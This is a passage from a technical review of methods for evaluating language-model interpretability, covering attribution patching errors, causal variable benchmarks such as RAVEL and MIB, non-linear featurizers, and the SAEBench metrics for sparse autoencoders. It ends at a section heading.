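Venhoff and colleagues say the search step limits their method, and other researchers have measured how inaccurate it can be. Syed and colleagues tested attribution patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. Its estimates were only weakly related to the effects measured by real patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Attribution patching still matched hand-found circuits better than the slower ACDC method on two of three tasks, so it seems to rank edges well enough to be useful even when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong.

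Matching a known circuit can be misleading, however. Hanna and colleagues asked instead whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit receives corrupted activations. The smallest circuit from plain attribution patching that contained 90% of the known IOI components had a faithfulness of 0. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both plain attribution patching and Hanna and colleagues' improved version levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from real patching quickly passed 0.8. Venhoff and colleagues used the same model, task and metric, but scored the edges with the average of two gradients.

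*AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of these errors that make important components look unimportant. The first is saturated attention. When a head already attends almost entirely to one token, a small change in its query or key has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would redirect the head. The edges in SAGE lead into the queries, keys and values of attention heads, so many of them are exposed to this problem. The second cause is cancellation, where positive and negative effects nearly add up to zero and a small error in either can hide the component.

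*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error for the five most important components of each task, as a share of the range of real effects. The error for plain attribution patching was 18% on IOI in GPT-2 Small, 17% on IOI in Gemma-2-2B, and 52% on a test of factual knowledge in Gemma-2-2B. One IOI head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

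They trace most of the error to the rest of the network's response to the change, and correct for it with the next term of the Taylor expansion:

change in L ≈ g·δ + ½δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The new term takes only one extra backward pass to compute. Adding this term lowered the error on IOI in GPT-2 Small to 12%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps lowered it to 3%. The misjudged head rose to 12th place.

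These findings probably matter less for SAGE than for research that aims to describe a whole circuit. With 300 edges per group, a head that falls from 7th to 27th may still be included. Averaging two gradients should also remove part of the error that Zhang and Wang describe, as it did in the example with L = e². A missed edge doesn't make the supervised vectors wrong at the places the search did find, but it does mean that the test covers less of the model's computation than it appears to, and that an edit may leave copies of the attribute untouched elsewhere. The flips to "the" might result from this.

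### In what sense the answers are known

Venhoff and colleagues describe their supervised vectors as approximations of ground truth features. The vectors reconstruct the activations at the chosen places well enough to preserve the model's output, and exchanging the vectors changes the output as intended. This is good evidence that the three attributes capture most of what those places contribute to the task. However, as with the original IOI dictionaries, another set of attributes might work equally well, and SAGE does not compare alternatives.

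The method is also only partly automatic. It searches for the locations itself, but someone has to invent the task, list its attributes, write pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one attribute, and choose a measure of success. Finding the locations was a major obstacle for IOI, where it had taken a separate research project. But for a task such as judging whether an argument is sound, listing the attributes would be harder, and attribution patching can't do that.

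Both tasks in the study were about as favourable as possible. In each, the model copies a token that is already in the prompt, and the attributes are the identities of two tokens and their order. Venhoff and colleagues say that future versions should include higher-level features and larger sets of values. Unlike RAVEL, which intervenes at a single site, SAGE can spread a test over many heads and positions. It might therefore suit concepts that a model represents in several places, but nobody has yet shown this for anything more abstract than word order.

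The paper also presents the method as suitable for "large frontier models", but the largest model it tests, Gemma-2-2B, has about two billion parameters and was small even in 2024. It is unclear whether a few hundred or a few thousand edges between attention heads would still account for a task in a much larger model, especially one that reasons over many tokens before it answers. The compute needed for attribution patching is a smaller concern, since Zhang and Wang ran it on models with up to nine billion parameters.

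### Experts and annotators as the source of answers

A later benchmark, *SAEBench*, cites SAGE but relies on other measures. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) takes its answers from experts instead of computing them from a task. AI agents search an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on Gemma-2-9B-IT, for the one latent that best represents a concept such as Portuguese or tax filing. The researchers then compare it with a latent that experts selected from the same SAE. The best agent's latents separated texts about the concept from other texts almost as well as the experts' did (92.9 against 98.9 out of 100). When the researchers used the latents to steer the model's output towards the concept, the best agent score was only 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' latents. The experts' choice is a useful standard for the agents, but it can't show that the SAE failed to learn a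 concept, because the reference is always one of the SAE's own latents.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, went back to images, where people have already labelled large collections. One dataset has bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as throat colour, and the other has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and looked for latents that match the labels.

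Their matching method allows several latents to stand for one attribute. Suppose an attribute is present in images 1 to 4 out of 8. Latent A is active on images 1 and 2, latent B on 3 and 4, and latent C on 1, 2, 3 and 5. The best single match by F₁ is C, with a score of 0.75. The new method instead selects by F₀.₅, which gives precision more weight than recall. A scores 0.83 on that measure and C still scores 0.75, so the method picks A, removes images 1 and 2 from the list, and then picks the latent that best fits the rest, which is B. Together, A and B match the attribute perfectly. This method penalises split features less than the coverage score from the chess and Othello study, which would have credited only the best single latent.

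Larger dictionaries are more likely to produce a match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Groups of latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. All the SAEs still scored well below linear classifiers trained on the same activations, as SAEs had on chess and Othello.

A latent could match "striped belly" only because it responds to a species that usually has one. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as the same bird with a solid and then a striped belly. The latents matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. If Δ_add is the average change for the added attribute (+1 for on, −1 for off, 0 for no change) and Δ_rem is the average for the removed one, the score is

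TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

The new measure fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, as it should, but one older measure rated an untrained SAE above the trained ones.

The two scores did not always rise together. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. On the everyday scenes, better matching did not predict a better response. Klotz and colleagues conclude that dictionaries of moderate size are the most interpretable. This may not hold for language models, since the image SAEs were far smaller than those in SAGE and the tests were different. If it does, the larger SAEs that did better in SAGE may not have been better in every respect.

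Using human labels avoids the search for a circuit, but the labels have errors and gaps. When Klotz and colleagues re-examined a sample of the bird pairs that had passed their automatic check, they rejected about 11%. They inspected every pair of everyday scenes by hand. A latent that tracks something nobody annotated gets no credit. Their test also measures how the latents respond to changes in the picture, not how the model responds to changes in the latents, so it can show that a latent tracks an attribute but not that the image model uses it.

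## Later tests of causal variables in language models

RAVEL got its poor result for SAEs from one small SAE, and used a classifier to choose which latents to swap. Later researchers tested public SAEs trained on far more text, and used the results of swaps to learn which latents to choose.

### Public SAEs on GPT-2 Small

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (September 2024), Chaudhary and Geiger compared four public SAEs for the model's residual stream. OpenAI's is a TopK SAE, and Joseph Bloom's is a standard SAE with an L1 penalty. Apollo Research trained the other two to also preserve the model's output ("end-to-end" training), and one of them to preserve the activations in later layers as well.

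The test used only two of RAVEL's attributes, country and continent. A method had to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. GPT-2 Small gets few of these facts right, so each prompt began with five solved examples, and Chaudhary and Geiger kept only cities that had one-token names and for which the model answered correctly. That left 40 cities, which make 1,600 ordered pairs for each attribute.

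For each set of units, they trained a mask that decides which ones to swap, using the procedure from DBM. The baseline was a mask over "neurons", by which they mean the entries of the residual stream. DAS served as an upper reference. It learned here from prompts about both attributes, as MDAS does. The Disentangle scores, in percent, were:

| Units swapped | Country, layer 1 | Continent, layer 1 | Country, layer 5 | Continent, layer 5 |
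|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end and later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs struggle to match neurons, but the accuracies for each attribute suggest that the neurons did not separate country from continent either. To change the country at layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons. The model then gave the new country 96% of the time but kept the original continent only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask swapped just 12% of the neurons. The model then kept the original country 97% of the time but gave the new continent only 48% of the time.

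Swapping everything in one case and nothing in the other would produce the same pattern if a little under half of the pairs share a continent. That strategy would score about (100 + 46)/2, or 73%. The OpenAI SAE scored no higher, so only DAS clearly separated country from continent.

Reconstruction error explains part of the SAEs' poor results. At layer 1, passing activations through the Bloom SAE without swapping anything left the model with only about half of its knowledge of these cities, so no choice of latents could have produced a high score. The OpenAI SAE preserved 95% of this knowledge at layer 1 and about 90% at layer 5, but it still failed to separate the attributes. The Apollo SAE with the extra training objective preserved at most 1% of the knowledge at layer 1, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that 86% of its country swaps produced the right country.

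DAS scored about 95% throughout the first seven layers. Chaudhary and Geiger infer that the model keeps country and continent in separate linear subspaces, which an SAE could in principle have found. But the training and test sets contained the same 40 cities, and GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear map can pick out almost any grouping of the cities, whether or not the model uses it. MDAS scored 73.4% in the original RAVEL study, where it had to separate six attributes on unseen cities.

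### Causal variables in MIB

*MIB*, released in April 2025, extended this kind of evaluation to larger models and other kinds of variables. One of its two tracks evaluates circuits, and the other evaluates featurizers on five tasks: RAVEL, indirect object identification, two-digit addition, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and GPT-2 Small, though not every model is tested on every task.

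Each task comes with a hypothesis about the steps by which a model reaches its answer. For addition, the hypothesis includes a variable for carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42, while in 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Replacing only the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second should change the answer to 32. To test a candidate for the carry inside the model, a researcher copies its value from the second prompt into the first and checks whether the model also answers "32".

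The multiple-choice tasks have two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter that labels it. Suppose the main prompt's options are labeled A to D and the correct one is D. In the other prompt, the labels are P to S and the correct one is Q, the second option. Swapping in the position from the other prompt should make the model answer "B", the second label in the main prompt. Swapping in the letter should make it answer "Q". Swapping the whole activation can't satisfy both predictions.

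To enter a method, researchers upload a trained featurizer, its inverse, and a list of the coordinates that hold the variable. They can add a script that chooses a different token in each prompt, since the correct option isn't always in the same place. The organisers run the swaps on a private test set and report the percentage that give the predicted answer. For indirect object identification, they instead report the error in a predicted logit difference. They use only prompts that the model answers correctly without an intervention.

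The RAVEL task covers a city's country, continent and language. Half of the test prompts are about the attribute the swap should change, and half are about the others, so the result is close to a Disentangle score for three attributes. A method that swapped nothing would again score about 50%, or somewhat more where cities share a value. The table gives the percentage at each method's best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets.

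| Method | Gemma-2-2B, continent | Gemma-2-2B, country | Gemma-2-2B, language | Llama-3.1-8B, continent | Llama-3.1-8B, country | Llama-3.1-8B, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 (75) | 67 (57) | 70 (62) | 83 (75) | 64 (58) | 70 (63) |
| Mask over raw dimensions | 71 (66) | 65 (53) | 58 (54) | 80 (68) | 59 (53) | 64 (58) |
| Mask over PCA components | 70 (63) | 53 (47) | 56 (50) | 74 (62) | 54 (48) | 57 (53) |
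| Mask over SAE latents | 72 (64) | 56 (49) | 59 (53) | 72 (64) | 57 (50) | 57 (55) |
| Whole vector | 62 (48) | 57 (49) | 56 (45) | 62 (53) | 53 (47) | 57 (47) |

DAS had the highest score in every column. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two large public collections, and a learned mask chose their latents. Even so, averaged over layers, they scored between one and four points below raw dimensions on every attribute. At the best layer, they were a point ahead on two attributes of Gemma-2-2B and behind in the other four cases. For country and language, they scored within four points of swapping the whole vector, which doesn't isolate any attribute.

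The position variable in the multiple-choice questions produced a bigger gap. On the simpler question set, which asks about the colour of an object, the SAE scored 65% at its best layer in Gemma-2-2B. Swapping the whole vector scored 77%, a mask over raw dimensions 84% and DAS 93%. These questions came with only about 100 training examples, which made it harder to learn a good mask.

On the harder multiple-choice questions, a mask over raw dimensions did better than DAS at finding the answer letter in Gemma-2-2B at its best layer (99% against 94%). No method convincingly found the carry variable when the models added numbers. All of them were at chance in Gemma-2-2B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, and DAS reached 65% at best in Llama-3.1-8B, which reads a two-digit number as one token. The models may add without a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that no rotation can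 isolate. The second possibility was a reason to try nonlinear featurizers.

### Non-linear featurizers

The BlackboxNLP workshop, an annual meeting on the analysis of neural language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team, led by Lea Hirlimann, entered the track for causal variables. The team submitted two extensions of DAS. One adds a small neural network to the step that combines the two activations, and the other adds only a tanh function, which maps each number to a value between −1 and 1.

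Both extensions did much better than DAS on RAVEL in Llama-3.1-8B. At the best layer, the tanh version raised the score from 83% to 89% for continent, from 64% to 79% for country, and from 70% to 79% for language. The version with the small network scored within a point of the tanh version on each attribute. The gains were smaller on the colour questions. On the carry, where a non-linear method might have helped most, the tanh version did no better than DAS.

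Arad and colleagues warn that the featurizer may have learned the causal variable itself, instead of finding one that the model uses. This concern is weaker if the evaluation leaves out the small network, which by their account operates only during training. The submitted featurizer would then still be a rotation, and the extra network would only have helped to find a better one. The gain would also show that ordinary DAS had fallen well short of the best linear result. Other methods can therefore be compared with DAS, but its score is not an upper limit on theirs.

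Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (July 2025) that any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves the task, if the featurizer can be any reversible map. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reversible map gives Paris the coordinates (1, 7) and Tokyo (2, 9), and a researcher claims that the first coordinate represents the continent.

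1. The map can tell the two cities apart because their activations differ. It can therefore assign 1 to every European city and 2 to every Asian one, however the model stores continents.
2. Swapping the first coordinate from Tokyo into Paris gives (2, 7). No real city has these coordinates.
3. The inverse map has to turn (2, 7) into some activation. Since no real input constrains the choice, it can be any activation from which the model answers "Asia".

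The swap then works perfectly, but only because of the map. A rotation has much less freedom in the last step, because its effect on the other points determines where it sends (2, 7).

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a map can be learned from data, since the proof shows only that one exists. They trained reversible neural networks as featurizers for the Pythia language models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification, and the causal variable was the order in which the sentence repeats its two names. With an eight-layer featurizer, swaps gave the predicted answer almost every time on held-out examples at every checkpoint of the 410-million-parameter model, including the one with random weights. That model begins to learn the task only at about training step 3,000. Featurizers of the same kind also aligned the algorithm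 with models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect score only once the large model had finished training, and their success roughly followed its accuracy on the task. This is evidence that a linear restriction makes the test informative, but a linear method will miss any variable that the model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complex a featurizer may be. Researchers had the same argument about probes some years earlier and never settled it.

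RAVEL is harder to game than this example suggests, because the same featurizer has to leave the city's other attributes unchanged and, in the Entity setting, work on cities that weren't in its training data. Neither requirement rules out a flexible featurizer that has learned the facts itself, and even linear DAS could control the output of very wide untrained networks. A high score for a more flexible featurizer is therefore hard to interpret unless the same featurizer fails on a network that hasn't learned the task.

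### Finding where an alignment fails

*Bucketing the Good Apples*, from May 2026, raises a different problem with high scores. An average over all swaps doesn't show which ones succeeded, and the successes may come from inputs on which the test is easy. Its procedure looks for these inputs:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Use DAS, MDAS or another method to find a subspace for the variable.
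3. Swap the subspace between every pair of inputs, in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer. Then search for large groups, or "buckets", in which at least 98% of the possible links are present.
4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input, which checks whether the grouping reflects something systematic.

In one demonstration, GPT-2 Small learned to decide whether "(p and q) or r" is true. At a token before the output position, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with 78% of swaps succeeding. In the largest bucket, "p and q" was false for most inputs. The final answer is the same as r on those inputs, so a subspace that holds only r looks like one that holds the answer, which the 78% average did not show.

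The study then used MDAS on RAVEL to isolate a city's language at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. Only 14.3% of swaps succeeded on held-out data, even though the training data gave extra weight to prompts about language. About 10% of possible links were present. The search found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, with about 98% of swaps succeeding in each. Swaps among the remaining cities rarely worked. The study concludes that MDAS had protected the other attributes only by "collapsing the target representation", leaving a subspace that distinguishes a few large language groups but can't transfer a language from one city to another.

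The 98% success rate inside each bucket doesn't even show that the subspace holds any information about language. When both cities are English-speaking, the right answer after the swap is "English", which the model would have output anyway, so a swap that changes nothing would succeed on every such pair. A subspace with no effect on language would also produce large buckets for the most common languages and a remainder in which most swaps fail.

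If the 14.3% is the Cause score and the swap left every other attribute intact, the Disentangle score would be 57%, about the same as DAS's overall score in the original RAVEL results. The score can be even higher when many cities share a value. Suppose half the cities in a test speak English and every other city has a language of its own. Both cities speak English in a quarter of all pairs, so a swap that does nothing has a Cause score of about 25% and a Disentangle score of up to 62.5%. Researchers could remove this effect by counting only pairs with different values, and could reveal a collapse by reporting the results for each value separately.

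Much higher Disentangle scores are safer to interpret. Iso can't exceed 100%, so a Disentangle score of 80% requires a Cause score of at least 60%. The same arithmetic suggests that a linear method can do better than 14.3% on this model. In MIB, DAS scored 70% for language in Llama-3.1-8B, so at least about 40% of its swaps on language prompts gave the right answer, including any where the cities shared a language. The method had to preserve two other attributes in MIB and five in the bucketing study, which may account for part of the difference. The training procedures also differed, so the collapse could be due to one failed training run or to a limit of MDAS.

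### Regions instead of directions

SAEs and DAS both describe activations by directions that have the same meaning everywhere in the space. In February 2026, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, proposed a method that drops this assumption. It is called a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), and it learns without labels to divide activations into regions. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a few directions of its own, the columns of Wₖ. An activation in that region is

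a = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where z gives its position within the region. In one model, for example, a region covers film and book genres, and directions inside it separate fantasy from crime. To test the method on MIB, Shafran and colleagues trained a mask over the regions and their directions, in the same way as for SAE latents.

MFA outperformed the SAEs in all eight comparisons. On RAVEL it led by 4 to 14 points. Its lead was largest on the continent attribute, where it scored 85.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 81.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, both slightly higher than DAS. MFA beat the mask over raw dimensions in five of the six RAVEL comparisons, but in neither of the two that used multiple-choice questions.

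The comparison favours MFA, however. Shafran and colleagues fitted it to the benchmark's own training prompts, using 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL, and reported the best combination of settings. The SAEs were trained on general text. In the earlier work on indirect objects, SAEs trained on the task's prompts gave much better control than those trained on web text. An SAE trained on the same city prompts would be a fairer comparison, but MIB's results don't include one.

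Splitting the space into regions doesn't explain MFA's gain on RAVEL either. When Shafran and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer, which treats the whole space as one region, the RAVEL scores stayed the same. On the multiple-choice questions, the same change lowered the score from 80.2% to 35.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 70.5% to 34.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, so regions do seem to matter there. MFA thus outperforms public SAEs in these tests, but its gain on city attributes probably comes from the training data or the statistical model of noise.

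### Whether the comparison is fair to SAEs

As in the original RAVEL study, DAS was trained on the kind of swap that the tests score, while the SAEs learned one dictionary for everything without labels. Chaudhary and Geiger, like the MIB paper, therefore treat DAS as a "skyline", a level to aim for. DAS's lead doesn't show that SAEs are bad at the job people train them for.

Unsupervised methods may also struggle with these attributes because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a method can separate two concepts only if its data include cases where one changes and the other doesn't. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method may recover a blend of the two. Moving from a European city to an Asian one usually changes the country too, except in countries such as Russia and Turkey that lie on both continents, so ordinary text contains few examples where only the continent changes.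 The labels for DAS supply such examples by requiring the model to put Paris in Asia and still give its country as France.

The comparison with raw dimensions is harder for defenders of SAEs to answer. MIB used the same procedure and the same labels to select SAE latents and to select raw dimensions of the activation, which have no special status in the residual stream. If SAE latents were close to the concepts that the model uses, a mask over them should have had a clear advantage over a mask over raw dimensions.

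Two handicaps might hide such an advantage. SAEs don't reproduce the activation exactly, as raw dimensions do, and this error did great damage in GPT-2 Small. A mask over latents also has to be learned over many more candidates from the same number of examples. Even so, for changing a known attribute with labelled examples available, these public SAEs gave no better control than the untransformed activation. A test built on a fixed list of attributes can't measure how well SAEs reveal concepts that nobody has labelled.

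The baseline's strength also doesn't mean that its individual units are interpretable. A mask can succeed by swapping hundreds of entries together, and in GPT-2 Small it swapped 89% of them. The recent claims about neurons, by Cammarata in October 2026 and by researchers at Anthropic in November, are about the units inside each layer's neuron block, each of which applies a non-linear function to its input. MIB explicitly uses "neuron" for a single dimension of any hidden vector, with or without such a function, and its RAVEL baseline uses dimensions of the residual stream. The recent claims therefore don't explain why the baseline did well, and its success isn't evidence for them.

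In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) extended MIB's circuit track to neurons in the stricter sense and to the latents of SAEs trained on the output of the same blocks. They score the SAE's reconstruction error as a separate component instead of discarding it. Their test measures which components a model needs for a task. To find out whether individual neurons separate a city's country from its language, someone would have to run the causal variable test on the same neurons.

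## SAEBench and scoring by proxy

RAVEL and MIB test a handful of attributes, while a public SAE can have tens of thousands of latents. Researchers who train a new kind of SAE want to know whether the whole dictionary is better than earlier ones, but they have no list of true features to compare it with. They therefore use proxy metrics, scores they can measure and hope will rise as an SAE recovers more of the true features. Until late 2024, the usual proxy was how well the SAE reconstructed activations at a given L0.

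*SAEBench* appeared in a test version in December 2024 and in full in March 2025. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, who had worked on the chess and Othello benchmark, led the project. They point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, yet we would learn nothing about the model from it. Their benchmark keeps the reconstruction score and adds seven others.

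SAEBench includes more than 200 SAEs trained to compare seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and P-anneal (which changes its sparsity penalty during training). The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with target L0 values from 20 to 640. They were trained for two models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. All the SAEs for a given model were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

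### What the eight scores measure

| Metric | Source of the answers | Measures the language model's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | the model's normal loss | yes |
| Automated interpretation | another model's predictions | no |
| Sparse probing | labels on texts | no |
| Feature absorption | linear probes for first letters | no |
| Spurious correlation removal | labels on texts | no |
| Targeted probe perturbation | labels on texts | no |
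| Unlearning | answers to exam questions | yes |
| RAVEL | facts about cities and laureates | yes |

Five of SAEBench's eight scores show what a latent responds to, or what a separate classifier can read from the SAE. They can't show that the language model uses that information.

The reconstruction score compares the language model's loss when its activations are left unchanged, replaced with the SAE's reconstructions, and replaced with zeros.

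Loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_normal − H_zero)

If the losses are 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the SAE and 10.0 with zeros, the score is (2.4 − 10.0)/(2.0 − 10.0) = 0.95. The loss with zeros is so high that a substantial rise, from 2.0 to 2.4, lowers the score by only 0.05. A high score also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features, since the infinite dictionary preserves the model's predictions without finding them.

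For automated interpretation, GPT-4o-mini reads passages on which a latent is active and describes what they have in common. It then receives 14 other passages, ten chosen at random and four on which the latent is active. Using only the description, it predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy. If the latent is inactive on all ten random passages, answering "inactive" every time would score 71%. A high score means that the latent's behaviour can be described in words, at least where it is strongly active, since the selection of passages favours strong activations. The latent may still combine several of the model's features or capture only part of one.

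Sparse probing uses labelled texts for 35 tasks, such as identifying the language of a document or a person's profession from a biography. For each task, it finds the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a classifier on that latent alone, and measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts. The benchmark also tries two and five latents. The single-latent test assumes that a good dictionary has one latent for each tested concept. If the model represents a profession through several features, a correct dictionary could lose points.

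The unlearning test tries to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. It selects latents that are often active on texts about that subject and rarely on Wikipedia articles, then sets them to a negative value whenever they would be active. The score depends on how far accuracy falls on multiple-choice biology questions, counting only settings that keep accuracy above 99% on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. The test uses only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly whatever the order of the options. Accuracy could fall because the knowledge is gone, or only because the edit disrupts the model whenever it reads about biology. Gemma-2-2B was also too weak for most existing tests of this kind, and only one was usable.

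### Feature absorption

As in the example of dogs and golden retrievers, a sparsity penalty can reward an SAE for leaving a general latent inactive when a more specific one applies. David Chanin and colleagues studied this effect in 2024 using the first letters of words. A latent for "starts with S" might be active on 95% of the tokens that start with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. On the token "short", the SAE can use its "short" latent alone, because that latent's direction already includes the "starts with S" direction.

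*SAEBench* measures the effect as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for each first letter on the model's activations, and treat the probe's direction p as the true direction for that letter.
2. Use sparse probing to find the SAE's main latent for the letter. Include further latents only if each raises the F₁ score by more than 0.03.
3. Take each token whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, and calculate how much every active latent contributes along p.
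4. If the main latents contribute less than the whole activation does, calculate the share that comes from other latents:

Absorption = other latents / (other latents + main latents)

Suppose the activation for "short" has a component of 10 along p, of which the "starts with S" latent contributes 2 and the "short" latent contributes 6. Absorption on this token is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. The benchmark averages absorption over tokens, counting those that fail the test in step 4 as zero, then subtracts the average from 1 so that a higher score is better.

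The score uses the probe as ground truth, so its reliability depends on whether p is the direction the model uses. The published settings are also permissive, because they count any other active latent that points even slightly towards p as absorbing the letter, including one that overlaps with p by chance.

A fault elsewhere in an SAE can affect its absorption score. In the December 2024 version, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than newer designs. After Karvonen and Rager improved the training procedure, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. Karvonen and Rager think the earlier score was good because many latents in those SAEs were never active.

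### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts in separate latents, by using the SAE to repair a biased classifier. It automates an earlier method, SHIFT, in which a person looks through the latents and switches off those irrelevant to the task. One of its examples uses biographies of professors and nurses. The accuracies below are invented.

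1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts the right answer perfectly in these data, so the classifier learns to use both gender and profession.
2. Test it on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. Suppose it is right 65% of the time.
3. Train a second classifier to predict gender, and find the 20 latents that contribute most to its predictions.
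4. Set those latents to zero and test the biased classifier again. Suppose its accuracy rises to 80%.
5. Compare this with a classifier trained on profession without the bias, which might reach 95%.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

SCR = (80 − 65) / (95 − 65) = 0.5

An SAE scores poorly if its gender latents also carry information about profession, because zeroing them removes some of what the classifier needs. It also scores poorly if it spreads gender over hundreds of latents, because zeroing 20 leaves most of the bias in place. Karvonen and Rager zero the latents instead of amplifying them because strongly amplifying a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when most of the concept is represented elsewhere. They also add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, so the classifier can still use any gender information that the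 SAE failed to capture.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes and doesn't need a biased dataset. For five professions, it trains one probe per profession, zeroes the latents most relevant to one of them, and checks which probes get worse:

TPP = average drop in accuracy for the matching probe − average drop for the other probes

(The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, although it treats higher scores as better.) If zeroing the latents for attorneys lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and that of the other probes by an average of 2, the result for attorneys is 0.23. The test assumes that the model separates the classes. If the model has a feature for office work that applies to both attorneys and accountants, an SAE that finds this feature could score lower as a result.

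### An easier version of RAVEL

*SAEBench* keeps RAVEL's Cause and Iso scores but changes most of the conditions. It uses different models and only six of the 23 attributes: the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate.

The selection of latents matters even more. A mask trained by MDBM on 7,000 example swaps now selects them, replacing the original study's classifier. The SAE still learns without labels, but its score now depends on supervised training for the task.

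A SAEBench score of 0.7 therefore shouldn't be read as a 21-point improvement on the 48.6% that the SAE scored in 2024. The supervised reference scores give some idea of how much the conditions matter. MDAS scored 60.1% across the original five entity types and 73.4% on cities, while a combination of MDAS and MDBM scores 87% in SAEBench. Part of that gain may come from combining the two methods, but neither involves an SAE, so better SAEs can't explain any of it. Comparing two SAEs within SAEBench is more useful because the model, attributes and training procedure are the same for both.

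### Better reconstruction, worse separation

SAE rankings often differ between metrics. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs, though fifth in reconstruction, did best on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, and were at or near the top on sparse probing. These results are for the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B at ordinary levels of sparsity. On absorption and SCR, Matryoshka SAEs led by 30% to 40%.

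The absorption result is partly to be expected, since a Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations from a small group of latents alone, which discourages it from leaving gaps in the general latents. Its lead on SCR and RAVEL is stronger evidence that the design helps, because those tests don't measure gaps directly.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to describe, but for most designs they did worse on absorption and SCR. Karvonen and Rager suspect that the larger SAEs split concepts into fragments, so that no small group of latents contains a whole concept. The decline in SCR generally persisted when they zeroed more than 20 latents, which suggests that it didn't occur only because 20 latents are a smaller part of a larger dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs mostly improved with size. Public Gemma Scope SAEs, with up to a million latents, also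 got worse on absorption, SCR and TPP as they grew.

No level of sparsity was best on every metric. Latents were easier to describe at low L0, while TPP and RAVEL scores were best at an L0 above 400, beyond the usual range of 20 to 200. SCR scores did not follow this pattern, although SCR is closely related to TPP. Karvonen and Rager recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and advise against combining the eight scores into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

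Some of these findings may not hold for other models. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because the small model represents professions and gender less clearly. The rankings also depend on how reliable the metrics are, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) later examined. SAEs trained on a network with random weights even scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the finished model.

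### Probing 113 datasets

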